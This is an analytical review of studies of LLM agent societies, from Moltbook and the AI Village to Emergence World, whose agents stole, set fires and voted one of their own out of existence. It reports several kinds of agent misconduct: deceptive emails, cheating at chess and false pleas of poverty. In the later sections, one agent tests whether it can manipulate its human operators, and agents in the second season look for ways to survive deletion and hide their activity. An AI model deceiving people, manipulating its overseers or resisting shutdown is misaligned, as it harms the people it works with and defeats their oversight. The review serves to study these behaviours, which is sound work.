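Moltbook, a discussion site modelled on Reddit, opened on 28 January 2026 for AI agents only. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that more than 150,000 agents registered within three days. They appeared to found a religion called Crustafarianism, publish manifestos against humanity and invent a secret language. Meta bought the platform on 10 March, according to *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026).

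*When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that an agent's owner writes the files that set its beliefs, personality and posting habits, so even an agent that runs unattended is playing a persona that a person wrote. Investigators also found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind Moltbook's claimed 1.5 million agents, and that poor security let anyone post as any agent.

Li tried to separate the two kinds of authorship by timing. Most agents on the site used software with a "heartbeat" that wakes them at set intervals, typically every four hours or more. An agent left to itself should post fairly regularly, and a person who steps in should disturb the rhythm. The measure is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their mean:

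$$\text{CoV} = \frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a value of about 0.18. Gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours have the same mean but give about 1.44. Li called accounts below 0.5 autonomous and those above 1.0 human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts in the first two weeks, 15.3% were autonomous on this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced, and the rest fell in between.

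Li then looked for the first post on each of six themes that had made the news. None came from a clearly autonomous account. The founder of Crustafarianism posted irregularly. The first anti-human post came from an account in the middle range, but such posts fell from 0.43% of the total to 0.06% after a 44-hour shutdown that forced owners to reconnect their agents. The habit of writing about "my human" came from the platform's instruction file.

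The percentages are less certain than they look. Neither the content of the posts nor the profile of the owner was associated with the timing classes, so the method depends mostly on evidence from the shutdown. Irregular accounts made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours afterwards, which Li takes as a sign that people were operating them. But Li also reports a surge of regular accounts in the days after the restart and says these needed no manual reconnection, which contradicts the first explanation. Automated agents don't always post on a regular schedule either. *Autoreflection* (2026) describes one called eudaemon_0, almost certainly automated, that published a post every 51 minutes on average and 6,224 comments in eleven days. Despite these problems, it is still safe to conclude that the religion and the manifestos cannot serve as evidence of what agents do when left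 alone.

Lasting relations on Moltbook were rare, no matter who was writing. Li counted a link whenever one account commented on another's post, and found 68,207 links but only 371 pairs of accounts that had commented on each other's posts. This gives a reciprocity of 1.09%, compared with 20–30% in typical human networks. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026), with data up to the end of July, also found less reciprocity on Moltbook than on Reddit. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) describes the early activity as closer to parallel reaction than to sustained conversation.

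Agents on Moltbook often used the language of attachment, but few formed lasting pairs. In *From Parasocial Scripts to Dyadic Persistence in Autonomous AI-Agent Communities*, Abolhasani, Firoozfar and colleagues (2026) searched 50,338 comments for intimate language, bids for a response, and claims to be like the original poster. All three were common, and the poster was more likely to return to a conversation that contained them. Bids for a response were also associated with pairs meeting again repeatedly.

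The share of links that ran both ways was much higher in Alisch and colleagues' small worlds, at 82% for direct messages. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because private messages naturally attract more replies than public comments. But more lasting pairs formed when the researchers limited their agents to a public feed, so such a feed does not by itself prevent attachment. Moltbook's size and turnover seem more likely causes of the difference. An agent cannot keep up a friendship with an account that has stopped posting, and 474 of the 629 accounts that first looked autonomous to Li did not post in the later part of the study.

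### Agents at work among people

In two further settings, agents dealt with people and the real internet. The AI Village, which the research group AI Digest started in April 2025, gives each agent a computer, an email account and a place in a group chat. Its staff assign the goals, so it is only partly an open world. In 2025, nineteen models worked on sixteen goals, at first for two hours each weekday and later for four (Tekofsky, *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*). By 2026, 27 agents were running eight hours a day, and every few weeks they could choose their own goals (Kozobarich, 2026, *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*). One sought philosophical conversations with humans, and another built a program to fetch NASA's picture of the day.

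The agents' relations in the village mostly followed their assignments. They were teammates when they raised money for charity, and competitors when the staff announced a contest to sell merchandise. During a period devoted to therapy, they gave one another "therapy nudges" to break out of repetitive behaviour. But in a contest to win the most computer games, agents announced which games they were beating, which they presumably would not have done if they had regarded the others as rivals. Other agents copied them and scored higher than they would have alone.

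The agents came to share beliefs that no one had assigned them. OpenAI's o3 once invented a contact list of 93 people for an event, and the other agents agreed that it existed. Every agent spent more than eight hours searching for it. The staff eventually removed o3 after months of such episodes. Individual characters also became recognisable. Gemini 2.5 Pro spent two weeks convinced that it was trapped, when it was only misclicking, and published a plea for help. Tekofsky warns that the village ran one copy of each model with one continuous memory, so a quirk may come from that copy's history rather than from the model. AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) still described the agents as having distinct characters after humans had been excluded from their chat.

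The other setting was a temporary community in Healdsburg, California. Edge Esmeralda (2026) planned for more than 500 people to spend up to four weeks there in June, with about 150 present at a time. Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* reports that 239 agents took part, each working for one resident. The agents recommended events, answered questions and looked for people their residents might like to meet.

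To arrange introductions, two agents compared what their owners wanted and either dropped the match or passed it on. The system found 9,688 possible connections from 505 stated wishes. It proposed 572 of these (about 6%) to the residents, and in 147 cases both people accepted and began to chat. The agents' negotiations were brief, with 82% ending within two exchanges and the median successful one lasting 4.9 seconds. The residents then took a median of twenty hours to agree, and any relationship that followed was between them rather than their agents.

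*AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘* (字母榜, 2026), roughly "AI socialises for its owners for a month and plays matchmaker 147 times", reports 147 introductions of every kind, not only romantic ones. About 35 of the wishes concerned dating and led to roughly 670 possible matches. One resident wanted a climber who read philosophy of mind and was serious about starting a family. Of the deployments, this one involved the most romance, but none of it was between agents.

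A resident built a public forum for the agents, who wrote 469 posts there and worked on a constitution for themselves. On 13 June, an agent called FollowtheFlowers answered another agent's proposal for cooperation, and Agent Plaza 03 then joined in. According to 字母榜, the records showed that both replies came from the same account. A researcher who counted relations by name would have mistaken that account for two agents in conversation. Some agents also invented details about their owners, so an agent's persona did not always match the person it worked for.

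### What recurs and what depends on the setting

| Simulation | Length | Models | Goals from the designers | Relations seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallville | 2 simulated days | gpt-3.5-turbo | One party, one candidacy for mayor | Family and friends (written in), new acquaintances, one date |
| Project Sid | 20 minutes to just over 4 hours | GPT-4o | A shared village goal; missionary work for 20 priests | Likes and dislikes, occupations, fellow believers |
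| Alisch and colleagues' world | 65 hours, ten runs | Qwen3.5-122B; others for comparison | None | Lasting pairs of unspecified kind |
| Moltbook | Since January 2026 | Chosen by owners | Set by owners | Few mutual ties; shared beliefs of uncertain authorship |
| AI Village | Since April 2025 | 19 models in 2025 | A new one every few weeks, with some free periods | Teammates, competitors, shared false beliefs |
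| California agent village | 4 weeks | Various, through a common service | Help one's owner | Brief negotiations, joint work on a constitution |

Shared belief appears under the widest range of instructions. News of a party, the vocabulary of a parody religion and belief in a contact list that never existed spread from one agent to others because agents read one another's text and tend to accept it. Occupations recur when there is work to divide, though the designers' goals largely determine which ones. Friendship, meaning only that two agents remember each other and keep talking, recurs in small populations with lasting memories. It was scarce on Moltbook, where thousands of accounts came and went.

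Romance between agents is much rarer. The only clear case here is Maria's invitation to Klaus, which came from a line in her description. Most of these researchers did not look for couples, however. Alisch and colleagues recorded who stayed in contact, and Abolhasani and colleagues put attachment and intimacy in a single category, so a few love affairs could have gone unnoticed in either study. Still, nothing suggests that agents in general start romances once they have company and time.

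Crime depends on the setting even more directly, since an agent can only break rules that exist, using the actions available to it. In one Project Sid experiment, 25 agents lived under a law that required them to pay a fifth of their goods in tax. They paid about that much, although there were no police. Agents in the AI Village, who could use the whole internet, misbehaved more. Agents cheated at chess by consulting a chess program, and Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, most of which contained false claims about partnerships or how many people used their products. Little of this misconduct was aimed at other agents. Emergence World had both a database of relationship types that included romance and tools for theft and arson, and some of its agents became lovers or arsonists.

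## The lovers and arsonists of Emergence World

Emergence AI built its town to compare language models. In the spring of 2026, the company ran five copies of it, each with the same ten characters but different models behind them. In one copy, two characters, Mira and Flora, reportedly declared each other romantic partners, and between them they set dozens of fires. Journalists' accounts differ on where this happened and why it ended.

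### Five copies of one town

In four of the worlds, all ten agents ran on a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini). In the fifth, the mixed world, two agents ran on Claude, two on GPT-5-mini, three on Grok and three on Gemini. Akkil and colleagues gave every world the same map of more than forty places and the same weather, news, tools and rules. The rules prohibited theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding. The simulation ran for fifteen days in real time, with the town's clock set to New York time.

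The world had no overall goal, but each agent had to keep earning the credits that paid for its energy. New credits came from a recurring contest in which agents pitched their recent achievements and voted on who deserved a grant. An agent could die by running out of energy or by vote. Any agent could put a proposal to the town hall, and if 70% of the agents supported it, an administrator program that they could not see carried it out. The administrator could amend the constitution, add a tool, or create or delete an agent.

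Agents have no other way to die, so neither a punch nor a fire can kill them, but both can make survival harder. For instance, an agent can recharge only at home, and a fire there locks it out.

The model was meant to be the only difference, and it nearly was, but the line of the prompt that names the model also changed.

### How the five worlds ended

The crime figures below come from Akkil and colleagues' announcement on the company's website, and most of the other details come from their paper. A crime here means a successful punch, theft or act of arson.

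| World | Alive at the end | Crimes | Town hall votes | New constitutional articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | 32 |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | A moderate number, 55–85% in favour | 12 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | The most of any world, with approval near 55% | 15 |
| Grok | 0, after about 4 days | 183 | A few, mostly in favour | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, within 7 days | 2 | None | 0 |

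Survival had little to do with crime. No agents died in the Gemini world, even though it had the most crimes, while the GPT-5-mini world lost all its agents after only two crimes. *AI社会实验* (roughly "AI social experiment", 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, describes the GPT-5-mini agents as talking about cooperation until they starved, because none of them worked to earn credits. Proposals reached their town hall, but nobody voted on them.

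The Claude world was orderly from the start. Its agents adopted twelve measures on the first day, including a standard that public research claims must be testable. Akkil and colleagues treat approval above 85% as rubber-stamping, so they do not read the 98% approval rate as a sign of healthy debate. The agents were not entirely honest either, since some begged for credits before they had run out.

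The researchers also gave each world a summary label, but the labels are less reliable than the counts. They labeled the Gemini world "shared hallucination with sustained conflict" because its agents kept up elaborate stories that matched nothing in the world's records. They labeled the GPT-5-mini world "dysfunction without governance", although their definition of that label requires an intact population. They put the mixed world in a separate category for complex cases, although with three survivors out of ten it meets their definition of "collapse".

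The company's announcement and the paper differ even on the voting figures. In the announcement, the mixed and Grok worlds both fall within the healthy band of 55–85% approval. In the paper, the mixed world is at the lower edge of that band, where gridlock begins, and approval in the Grok world is described only as "high".

### A feud in ninety minutes

Most of the crimes in the Grok world were assaults. 虎嗅网 reports that there were more than a hundred attacks and six fires, and that the police station burned down. Akkil and colleagues printed a log from the first day that shows how the fighting developed.

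As Blackbox and Anchor traded the first punches, Blackbox demanded payment for something the excerpt doesn't explain, and Anchor complained that Blackbox's "whispers dodge verification". Flora threatened Anchor over "stagnant pitches" and announced that "tax evaders pay first". Her theft five minutes later was serious because a thief takes everything the victim has, up to ten credits. Anchor told her to return double the amount or face a bounty.

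In 73 minutes the quarrel had escalated from a punch to a robbery to a threat of collective punishment. The exchange looks like the start of a feud because Blackbox, Flora and Anchor all spoke in terms of debt. An agent that describes its blow as a repayment invites the other to think another repayment is due. This gives the other agent a reason to strike back, and that reason stays in both agents' memories. Anchor's bounty would have escalated the quarrel further by paying other residents to join in.

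The two quarrels were not yet a feud between two camps, because Anchor was a party to both and Flora gave no sign of acting on Blackbox's behalf. Her complaint had more to do with her job, which is to make inaction expensive. In the Claude world, the agent named Flora had the same concern on the same day. She proposed an "Inaction Tax" that would redistribute credits from stagnant agents, six others voted for it, and it became law. Both Floras tried to take money from idle residents, but the one in the Claude world used legislation where the other used robbery. The difference in model is the most obvious explanation, although comparing one day in each world cannot rule out chance.

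The feud may have contributed less to the end of the Grok world than the sequence of events suggests. Its residents held few votes, so most of the ten probably ran out of energy. Theft took credits that the victims needed, and fighting left less time to earn more. But the GPT-5-mini agents also starved with almost no fighting, and the Gemini agents fought for fifteen days without a death.

### Which Mira and which Flora

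All five worlds had the same cast, so there were five Miras and five Floras. The Substack newsletter AI Governance Lead placed the romance in the all-Gemini world. ThePrint placed it in the mixed world, and 虎嗅网 placed the pair's alliance and the fires there too. The two worlds are easy to confuse because Gemini 3 Flash ran Mira and Flora in both. The company's announcement names the two agents but not their world.

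Mira's death points to the mixed world, where seven agents died. She died by a vote of the residents, but Akkil and colleagues report that all ten agents survived in the Gemini and Claude worlds, and the GPT-5-mini agents never voted. In the Grok world, Mira ran on Grok rather than Gemini and could not have lived past about the fourth day. The researchers ran each configuration several times and published figures from a single run, so the episode could in principle come from an unpublished run of the Gemini world, though nothing suggests that it does.

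### The affair and the fires

There is little first-hand evidence for the romance. In the paper, Akkil and colleagues count the pair's crimes but do not mention a love affair. In the announcement, they refer to a breakdown of "relationship stability" before Mira's death but do not specify the kind of relationship. ThePrint reported that the two had labeled each other romantic partners. 虎嗅网 describes the same relationship as an alliance that brought two Gemini agents to power and later broke up.

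A label in each direction would be solid evidence of a declared partnership, and anyone with the database could check it quickly. But it would meet only the first part of the standard set out earlier for a claim such as "Flora loves Mira". There is no published evidence for the other parts, which are repeated references in the agents' own writing and a change in how they treated each other. "Lovers" therefore describes what the two reportedly declared, and it is unknown whether they also behaved that way.

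The fires are much better documented. According to Akkil and colleagues, Flora burned three buildings on the fourth day and twelve on the twelfth. *The AI Experiment That Ended With Death*, an investment newsletter from Stansberry Research, gives the most detailed chronology of the pair, but it is a weaker source and wrongly assigns two characters to each company's model. It reports that a change in economic policy on the fourth day left three agents without energy, and that Mira called their deaths a "successful purge". On the fifth day, according to the newsletter, Flora burned the town hall and the public library, and Mira burned the police station. It reports that the two then ruled the town through arson, theft and assault, and published propaganda that presented their actions as political projects.

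ThePrint gives a different list of buildings (the town hall, a seaside pier and an office tower) and a different motive. It describes a couple who were upset by the town's broken government and decided together to set the fires.

The published details do not establish that the two agents planned the harm together. Two agents who set fire to different buildings on the same day might have agreed on a plan, or one might have copied the other, or each might have responded to the same political dispute. A message between them that named a target beforehand would be evidence of a plan. The romance may also have been irrelevant to the fires. Both accounts describe political motives, and neither describes one agent setting a fire for the other's sake.

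Akkil and colleagues also report that an agent named Mira began to treat the human operators as experimental subjects and tested whether her posts on the town billboard could manipulate them. They present this as awareness of the simulation's limits. They do not say which of the five worlds this happened in, and Mira's job in all of them was to run social experiments.

### Mira's vote

The vote probably took place in the last few days. Flora was still setting fires on the twelfth day. Lovely's statistical post from that day covered five agents, perhaps all who were left. Three agents, including Kade and Lovely, were alive at the end. Stansberry Research lists both Mira and Flora among the seven dead, so they may have been the last two to die. None of these accounts gives the cause of Flora's death.

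Akkil and colleagues call the episode "self-termination" and write that Mira cast the decisive vote for her own removal. A proposal needs votes from 70% of the agents, which means seven of ten, four of five, or three of four. Mira's vote could be decisive only if the proposal was exactly one vote short, so in each case a majority of the other residents must already have voted to delete her. She probably did not propose her own removal, because the system counts a proposer's vote automatically.

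Most of Mira's neighbours had already supported the sentence when she consented to it. Her choice is still striking, because she could have blocked the sentence, at least temporarily, by voting against it or not voting. But the press accounts leave out the other voters, which makes the story seem like one of private despair.

In her diary, Mira called the vote "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". The company quoted only this line, and commentators have interpreted it in very different ways. AI Governance Lead called the vote an act of remorse. Stansberry Research wrote that Mira voted for her own death because she had taken part in the cruelty. 虎嗅网 compared her choice to Camus's question of whether life is worth living.

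The line presents the vote as a way for Mira to stay consistent with something, perhaps her principles or her account of herself. It contains no apology and doesn't mention Flora or the fires. Remorse is a possible motive, and so is heartbreak, since Akkil and colleagues place the vote after the relationship had broken down. The rest of the entry and the entries from the days before would be much better evidence than the single sentence the company chose.

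### Who committed the crimes

Akkil and colleagues broke down the violations in the mixed world by agent. The last column gives violations as a share of each agent's actions.

| Agent | Model | Violence | Thefts | Fires | Total | Share of actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flora | Gemini | 77 | 9 | 28 | 114 | 7.8% |
| Mira | Gemini | 66 | 11 | 25 | 102 | 3.1% |
| Blackbox | Grok | 8 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1.4% |
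| Horizon | GPT-5-mini | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 2.0% |
| Kade | Claude | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0.07% |
| Anchor | Gemini | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0.6% |
| Spark | GPT-5-mini | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Anvil | Grok | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2% |
| Genome | Grok | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Lovely | Claude | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| All | | 158 | 24 | 55 | 237 | |

Mira and Flora committed similar numbers of violations, together accounting for 216 of the 237 (91%). The shares imply that Mira took about 3,300 actions and Flora fewer than 1,500, so Flora broke the rules more than twice as often per action. Anchor also ran on Gemini and had a job that called for confrontation, but its violation rate was a thirteenth of Flora's, so the model alone does not explain Mira and Flora's behavior. However, Anchor took only about 500 actions and probably died early, before the worst of the fires.

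The total of 237 is 115 lower than the 352 crimes that the company reported for the same world. A difference in definition cannot explain the gap, because the lower count appears to use the broader definition of crime. The researchers describe the 237 as punches, thefts and arson, but they also report that Kade's three violations, committed after Flora had burned Kade's home, were two thefts and a threat. The column for violence must therefore include at least one threat, while the 352 should include none.

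The counts of Flora's fires do not match either. The breakdown lists 28, but elsewhere in the paper the researchers report 56, one more than the breakdown records for the entire world. Kade's complaint to Flora on the tenth day suggests more than 28, though an agent's own tally is weak evidence. Kade accused her of having burned 27 buildings, and the twelve she burned two days later would bring her total to 39. Since 56 is exactly twice 28, one of the counts may have recorded each fire twice or missed every second one. Neither error would reconcile the totals, because doubling every fire in the table brings the sum only to 292. Stansberry Research has another set of figures, with 65 arsons and more than fifty thefts and assaults.

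It is still safe to conclude that two agents, Mira and Flora, did most of the damage, though the figure of 91% is less certain. If other agents had committed all 115 of the missing crimes, the two would still account for about 61% of the total, or somewhat less if many of their 216 violations were threats.

Given the two main offenders' share of the crime, their deaths may explain why it levelled off in the mixed world after rising steeply. This is a simpler explanation than those Akkil and colleagues suggest, which are that the behaviour had reached saturation or that the population had developed some restraint. In the announcement, they also connect the plateau, which they date from 8 April, with the deaths of seven agents. The dates are only roughly right, since Flora's twelve fires probably came on 9 April. An automatic classifier that also picks up attempts and mentions of past crimes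 flagged 187 more actions between 9 and 12 April, and only three in the next two days.

### One published run, and a second season

Akkil and colleagues offer their results as illustrations of what the platform can reveal, and make no causal claims about the models. They report that the general outcome of each world was the same in every run, but they do not give the number of runs or the range of results. Every world had the same ten characters in the same jobs. They chose models partly for cost, which is why three of the four have "Fast", "Flash" or "mini" in their names, and they note that flagship models might have behaved differently.

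These limits matter more for Mira and Flora than for the worlds overall. A general outcome that recurs in several runs is probably not an accident. But the researchers do not report whether Mira and Flora became a couple in any other run of the mixed world, or in the Gemini world, where the same model also played both. Without that information, we can't tell whether the set-up regularly produces the romance or whether it happened only once.

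The company went further in the announcement. It noted that the Gemini world was both the richest in ideas and the most violent, and suggested that agents built for creativity may be "structurally predisposed" to instability. The counts of public writing give this little support. The mixed world produced 360 posts and 352 crimes, the Gemini world 281 posts and 683 crimes, and the Claude world 249 posts and no crimes.

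Access to the data is also less certain than the paper implies. Akkil and colleagues list the logs among the materials they release, but they described the full record of tool calls as "coming soon" on the project's repository page. That record could show who set each fire and whether Mira and Flora discussed the fires beforehand.

Emergence AI has since run the experiment again in a different form. The repository page announced a second season with newer and larger models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In July, an interview with the company's chief executive on the French business site JDN, *Satya Nitta (CEO d’Emergence AI)* (2026), reported that the season was under way. 华尔街见闻's *研究显示AI智能体在模拟实验中撒谎、偷窃，投票“杀死”同类* (roughly, "Study shows AI agents lie, steal and vote to 'kill' their own kind in a simulation"), a Chinese news item credited to Bloomberg, reports the results.

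The second season ran seven worlds for sixteen days, and the researchers staged shocks such as phishing attacks and false information. In one scenario, agents accepted other agents' false claims without checking them and voted to "kill" a resident. When they thought humans might end the experiment, they looked for ways to survive deletion. 华尔街见闻 also reports that agents gave in to social pressure, tried to hide their activities and developed a language that human observers found hard to follow. Its report mentions no couples. Because the second season changed the models and added the shocks at the same time, even a new romance in it would not show whether Mira and Flora would get together again under the original conditions.

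## Roles written into prompts, tools and rules

The simplest explanation for the lovers and arsonists of Emergence World is that the designers suggested those roles and the agents adopted them. On the project's repository page, Akkil and colleagues advertise a world with "No scripts", in which agents form relationships and build alliances on their own. That is true in the sense that nobody told Flora to burn the library, but the prompt and tool descriptions contain a good deal of guidance on how to behave, some of it about love and violence.

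### What the designers offered

Near the end of the prompt, under the heading "BIAS TOWARD ACTION", the designers advise every agent to hug, kiss and flirt, because such gestures are "more memorable than words". They also warn that agents who only talk or watch lose energy and influence faster.

Influence is one of four needs that the prompt displays as scores, along with knowledge, self-care and energy. An agent can restore it by getting proposals accepted, by publishing, or by asserting "social dominance" through physical acts. The designers' five examples are punching, intimidating, kissing, flirting and hugging, so affection and aggression both count towards the same score. The tool catalogue lists no such effect for hugging or flirting, so the software may never have raised anyone's score for them, but the prompt's wording still affects what the model does.

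An agent can record its opinion of a colleague only by picking one of the twenty ready-made relationship labels. It can't write its own description, such as "good with numbers, unreliable with money", and the labels for romantic partner and rival are easy choices when a relationship is ambiguous. The chosen label appears in every later prompt under a heading such as "Close Bonds" or "Tensions", so a label picked for little reason can influence the agent for days.

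The job descriptions give the agents motives. Flora's and Anchor's refer to destabilising rivals and manufacturing conflict. Blackbox is told to take what it can and to trade, expose or weaponise what it learns. Mira is told to spread strategic information and bring together agents who would not normally meet, with the aim of predicting their behaviour well enough to steer it. The constitution's third article adds to these motives by treating stagnation as a breach of the social contract and counting only changes to the state of the world as action, which would include a fire.

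The clearest invitation to play a role is in the description of the arson tool. The designers warn that arson is an extreme criminal act and reserve it for cases where "your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". They address the model as someone playing a character and make that character's state of mind the condition for setting a fire. Because the model also writes that state of mind, it can meet the condition whenever a fire seems to fit the story.

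### How the prohibitions reached the model

Akkil and colleagues list five prohibited acts and report that the agents received these prohibitions through the constitution, notes in the system prompt, and the descriptions of individual tools. The texts in their appendices cover the prohibitions less consistently than this account suggests.

| Act | System prompt | Tool description | Starting constitution |
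|---|---|---|---|
| Punching | "criminal" | "illegal" | No mention |
| Theft | "illegal, risky" | "a criminal act" | No mention |
| Arson | No mention | "an extreme criminal act" | No mention |
| Deception | No mention | No dedicated tool | Only a rule that claims of progress need evidence |
| Hoarding | No mention | No dedicated tool | No mention |

None of the five starting articles bans violence, theft or arson. The appendices contain no outright ban on deception or hoarding, and elsewhere in the paper Akkil and colleagues classify deception among the acts that break no explicit rule.

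The model reads the system prompt at the start of every turn and the tool descriptions whenever it chooses a tool. It reads the constitution only if the agent makes a separate call for it. The model therefore read the ban on arson in the same few lines that offered the tool. About forty of the tools appear when the agent's recent reasoning suggests that they are relevant, and Akkil and colleagues include arson among them in the company's announcement. An agent that had been writing about a grievance was probably more likely to be shown a tool for acting on it. It is unclear how much this mattered, because the paper also states that every agent had access to every tool.

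Most of the prohibitions are statements of the town's law, such as "Physical assault is illegal in Emergence World". Characters in stories often break the law, so a model that treats its task as fiction could accept these statements and still write a character who commits the crime. An instruction to the model itself, such as "never call this tool", would leave less room for that reading, though the model might disobey it.

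The designers say they included the three criminal tools to create "genuine moral dilemmas", and a dilemma needs an option that an agent can really take. This is a reasonable way to find out which models take it, but it weakens the announcement's suggestion that agents find ways to circumvent guardrails. Flora broke a town rule when she burned a building, but she did not have to circumvent a guardrail to do it.

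### One prompt and five different towns

The prompt explains well which roles were available. The official count includes only the three types of crime for which the designers built tools, and the couple appeared in a town whose software had a label for couples and whose prompt recommended kissing. The prompt explains much less well who took the roles, since the Claude world recorded no crimes and the Gemini world recorded 683, although both had the same arson tool and the same advice.

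The prompt may still have made a difference, since a prompt can be necessary for a behavior even if some models ignore it. Akkil and colleagues changed the models and kept the text the same, so their experiment can show differences between models but can't measure the text's effect. Without the flirting advice, the mixed world might have produced the same couple or no couple at all.

The job descriptions vary within each town, which allows a rough test of their influence. If they mattered a great deal, the same characters should rank highest for crime whichever model runs them. Kade's job is to take risks that other agents avoid. In the Grok world, violations made up 3.6% of Kade's actions, compared with 4.6% for all Grok agents, and in the Claude world Kade committed none in 1,826 actions. For Kade, the model evidently mattered more than the job. Anyone with the full logs could produce the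 same breakdown for all ten characters in all the single-model worlds, which would be far more informative.

Written prohibitions may have influenced the Claude agents, but the evidence is thin. The agents committed none of the acts labelled criminal in the prompt and tools. They did plead poverty while holding credits, which the published text does not address, and credit records confirmed 18 such cases, more than in any other world. However, one false plea sent to five neighbours counts as five cases, and Akkil and colleagues trace all the flagged Claude actions to about six episodes.

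Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reports that the company's researchers instead attribute the crimes to the ample time the agents had to develop distinct personalities. That may help explain why Flora burned more buildings in the second week than in the first, but it can't explain the violence in the Grok world, where the first punch came within hours of the start.

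### The controls that are missing

To find out what the text contributed, someone would have to remove parts of it one at a time and run the town again.

Replacing the twenty types with an empty text field would remove the labels. If two agents then wrote that they were in love, the idea could not have come from the list. If they described each other as trusted colleagues, the list probably contributed to the use of "romantic partner". Deleting three sentences and taking the five examples out of the passage on Influence would remove the advice to touch, while leaving the hugging and kissing tools in place.

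The arson description needs more care because one sentence contains both the ban and the licence. If a researcher deleted the whole sentence and the number of fires changed, it would be hard to tell which half was responsible. Testing four versions would separate their effects: one with both halves, one with only the ban, one with only the licence, and one with neither. The last version would say only that the building burns for four hours and nobody can enter.

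Each version would have to run several times, on at least two models that behaved differently the first time. Running four versions five times on each of two models would require forty towns, which would be expensive at fifteen days each. But Akkil and colleagues report that the worlds diverged within the first week, so shorter runs should be long enough for crime to develop, though probably not for a slow romance. Researchers can also switch off the platform's live news and weather, which would remove one source of accidental differences. In the announcement, the company lists "controlled input conditions" among its plans, but the second season, as reported, changed the models and introduced shocks instead.

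### When researchers deleted the steering

Other researchers have made such deletions in simpler simulations. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025, expanded September 2026) reviews 576 simulations from 350 papers. The researchers gave six recent models the instructions from each simulation and asked what the experiment was about. The models identified the goal in 65.2% of cases. A model that recognises a famous experiment may produce the result it has read about.

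The reviewers also asked the six models whether the instructions contained anything that could steer agents toward the behaviour under study. On average the models flagged 50.6% of the simulations, but GPT-5.6 flagged 72% and Gemini 3.7 only 27%. The models also tended to count ordinary personality traits as steering when human experts did not. The true share could easily be well above or below half. The abstract describes what the models flagged as constraints that "pre-determined the outcome", which is a stronger claim than the one they were asked to judge.

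The reruns are better evidence. The reviewers repeated five published experiments after removing the problem they had identified:

- In a study of fake news, the original prompt told agents to show confirmation bias. Without that line, the share of agents who believed the news fell from 56% to 33%.
- In a version of the telephone game, agents had to pass on a message "as accurately as possible". Without the instruction, the message decayed faster.
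- Agents followed the majority less often when they had to gather their peers' opinions from a discussion instead of reading a tally.
- In a study of friends and enemies, agents originally saw labels for everyone's relations. They settled into the pattern that the psychologist Fritz Heider predicted, in which the enemy of an enemy becomes a friend, in 61% of cases. When the reviewers hid the labels and let the agents talk, the figure fell to 34%.
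- In a study of how networks grow, a few agents still collected far more friends than the rest, even when newcomers could no longer see how many friends anyone had.

The study of friends and enemies is the closest parallel to Emergence World. Its agents often cited Heider's theory in their reasoning and acted on it when they could see the labels, but when the labels were hidden, an agent that had befriended two enemies usually remarked on the awkwardness and kept both friends. A list of relations under headings such as "Tensions" might likewise encourage a model to complete a familiar pattern. The parallel is loose because agents in Emergence World chose their own labels and their prompts listed only their own relations.

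The five reruns also don't show that most of the 576 results would disappear, because the reviewers picked experiments that had released their code and already broke a rule against either steering or giving away the purpose.

Steering seems to be the bigger of the two problems for open-ended towns. The review covers ten such societies, and the percentages imply that the reviewers could score eight of them for both problems. In seven of the eight, the purpose stayed hidden from most of the models, but only three were free of steering. This makes sense because a model has little to guess in a town with no single task, and designers have to write a lot of text before agents can live in it.

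The reviewers' principles concern claims about human society, so they exempt studies concerned only with how a group of machines behaves. Emergence World falls largely under that exemption, but the reviewers' test for steering is still useful. An instruction counts as steering if the simulation would run without it but the reported behaviour would probably vanish. The rule that agents die without energy is not steering, because the town's economy depends on it. The town would run without the advice to kiss, but without controls we can't tell whether the reported behaviour would vanish.

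### The wider critique and the simulators' reply

Larooij and Törnberg raised a more general doubt in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025). Agent-based models, older simulations with hand-coded rules, were already difficult to validate against the real processes they represent, and Larooij and Törnberg argue that language models make this harder. As *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) summarises their case, the agents may act more realistically, but their workings are opaque, their behaviour varies by chance, and small changes to a prompt can alter the result. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) points out that researchers usually check whether agents stay in role and talk plausibly, and that these checks reveal little about whether the group behaves as a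 real one would.

Towns are especially hard to check. According to *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), open-ended simulations involve more design choices about communication, memory and feedback than a fixed game does, so more settings could be producing the result. Many published descriptions omit some of these settings. *ODD+LLM* (2026), a proposed reporting standard, scored how fully earlier studies specified their prompts, and only two of 22 scored cases earned full marks for the order and placement of a prompt's parts. Akkil and colleagues did better by printing their template, and the criticisms above would not be possible without it.

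Defenders of simulation reply that it allows experiments that would be unethical or impossible with people. *Agentic Large Language Models* mentions simulated studies of hurricanes, inflammatory messages and a universal basic income, and recommends treating the results as hypotheses to test elsewhere. *SocioVerse2* (2026) first tested its method by replacing the hand-coded rules of well-known models with language-model decisions and checking whether the same group behaviour appeared, and then turned to policy questions. The PIMMUR reviewers accept this test as a first step but object that matching another model does not show that a simulation matches the real world. Researchers can also vary the wording of a prompt systematically and see which results hold, as *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes.

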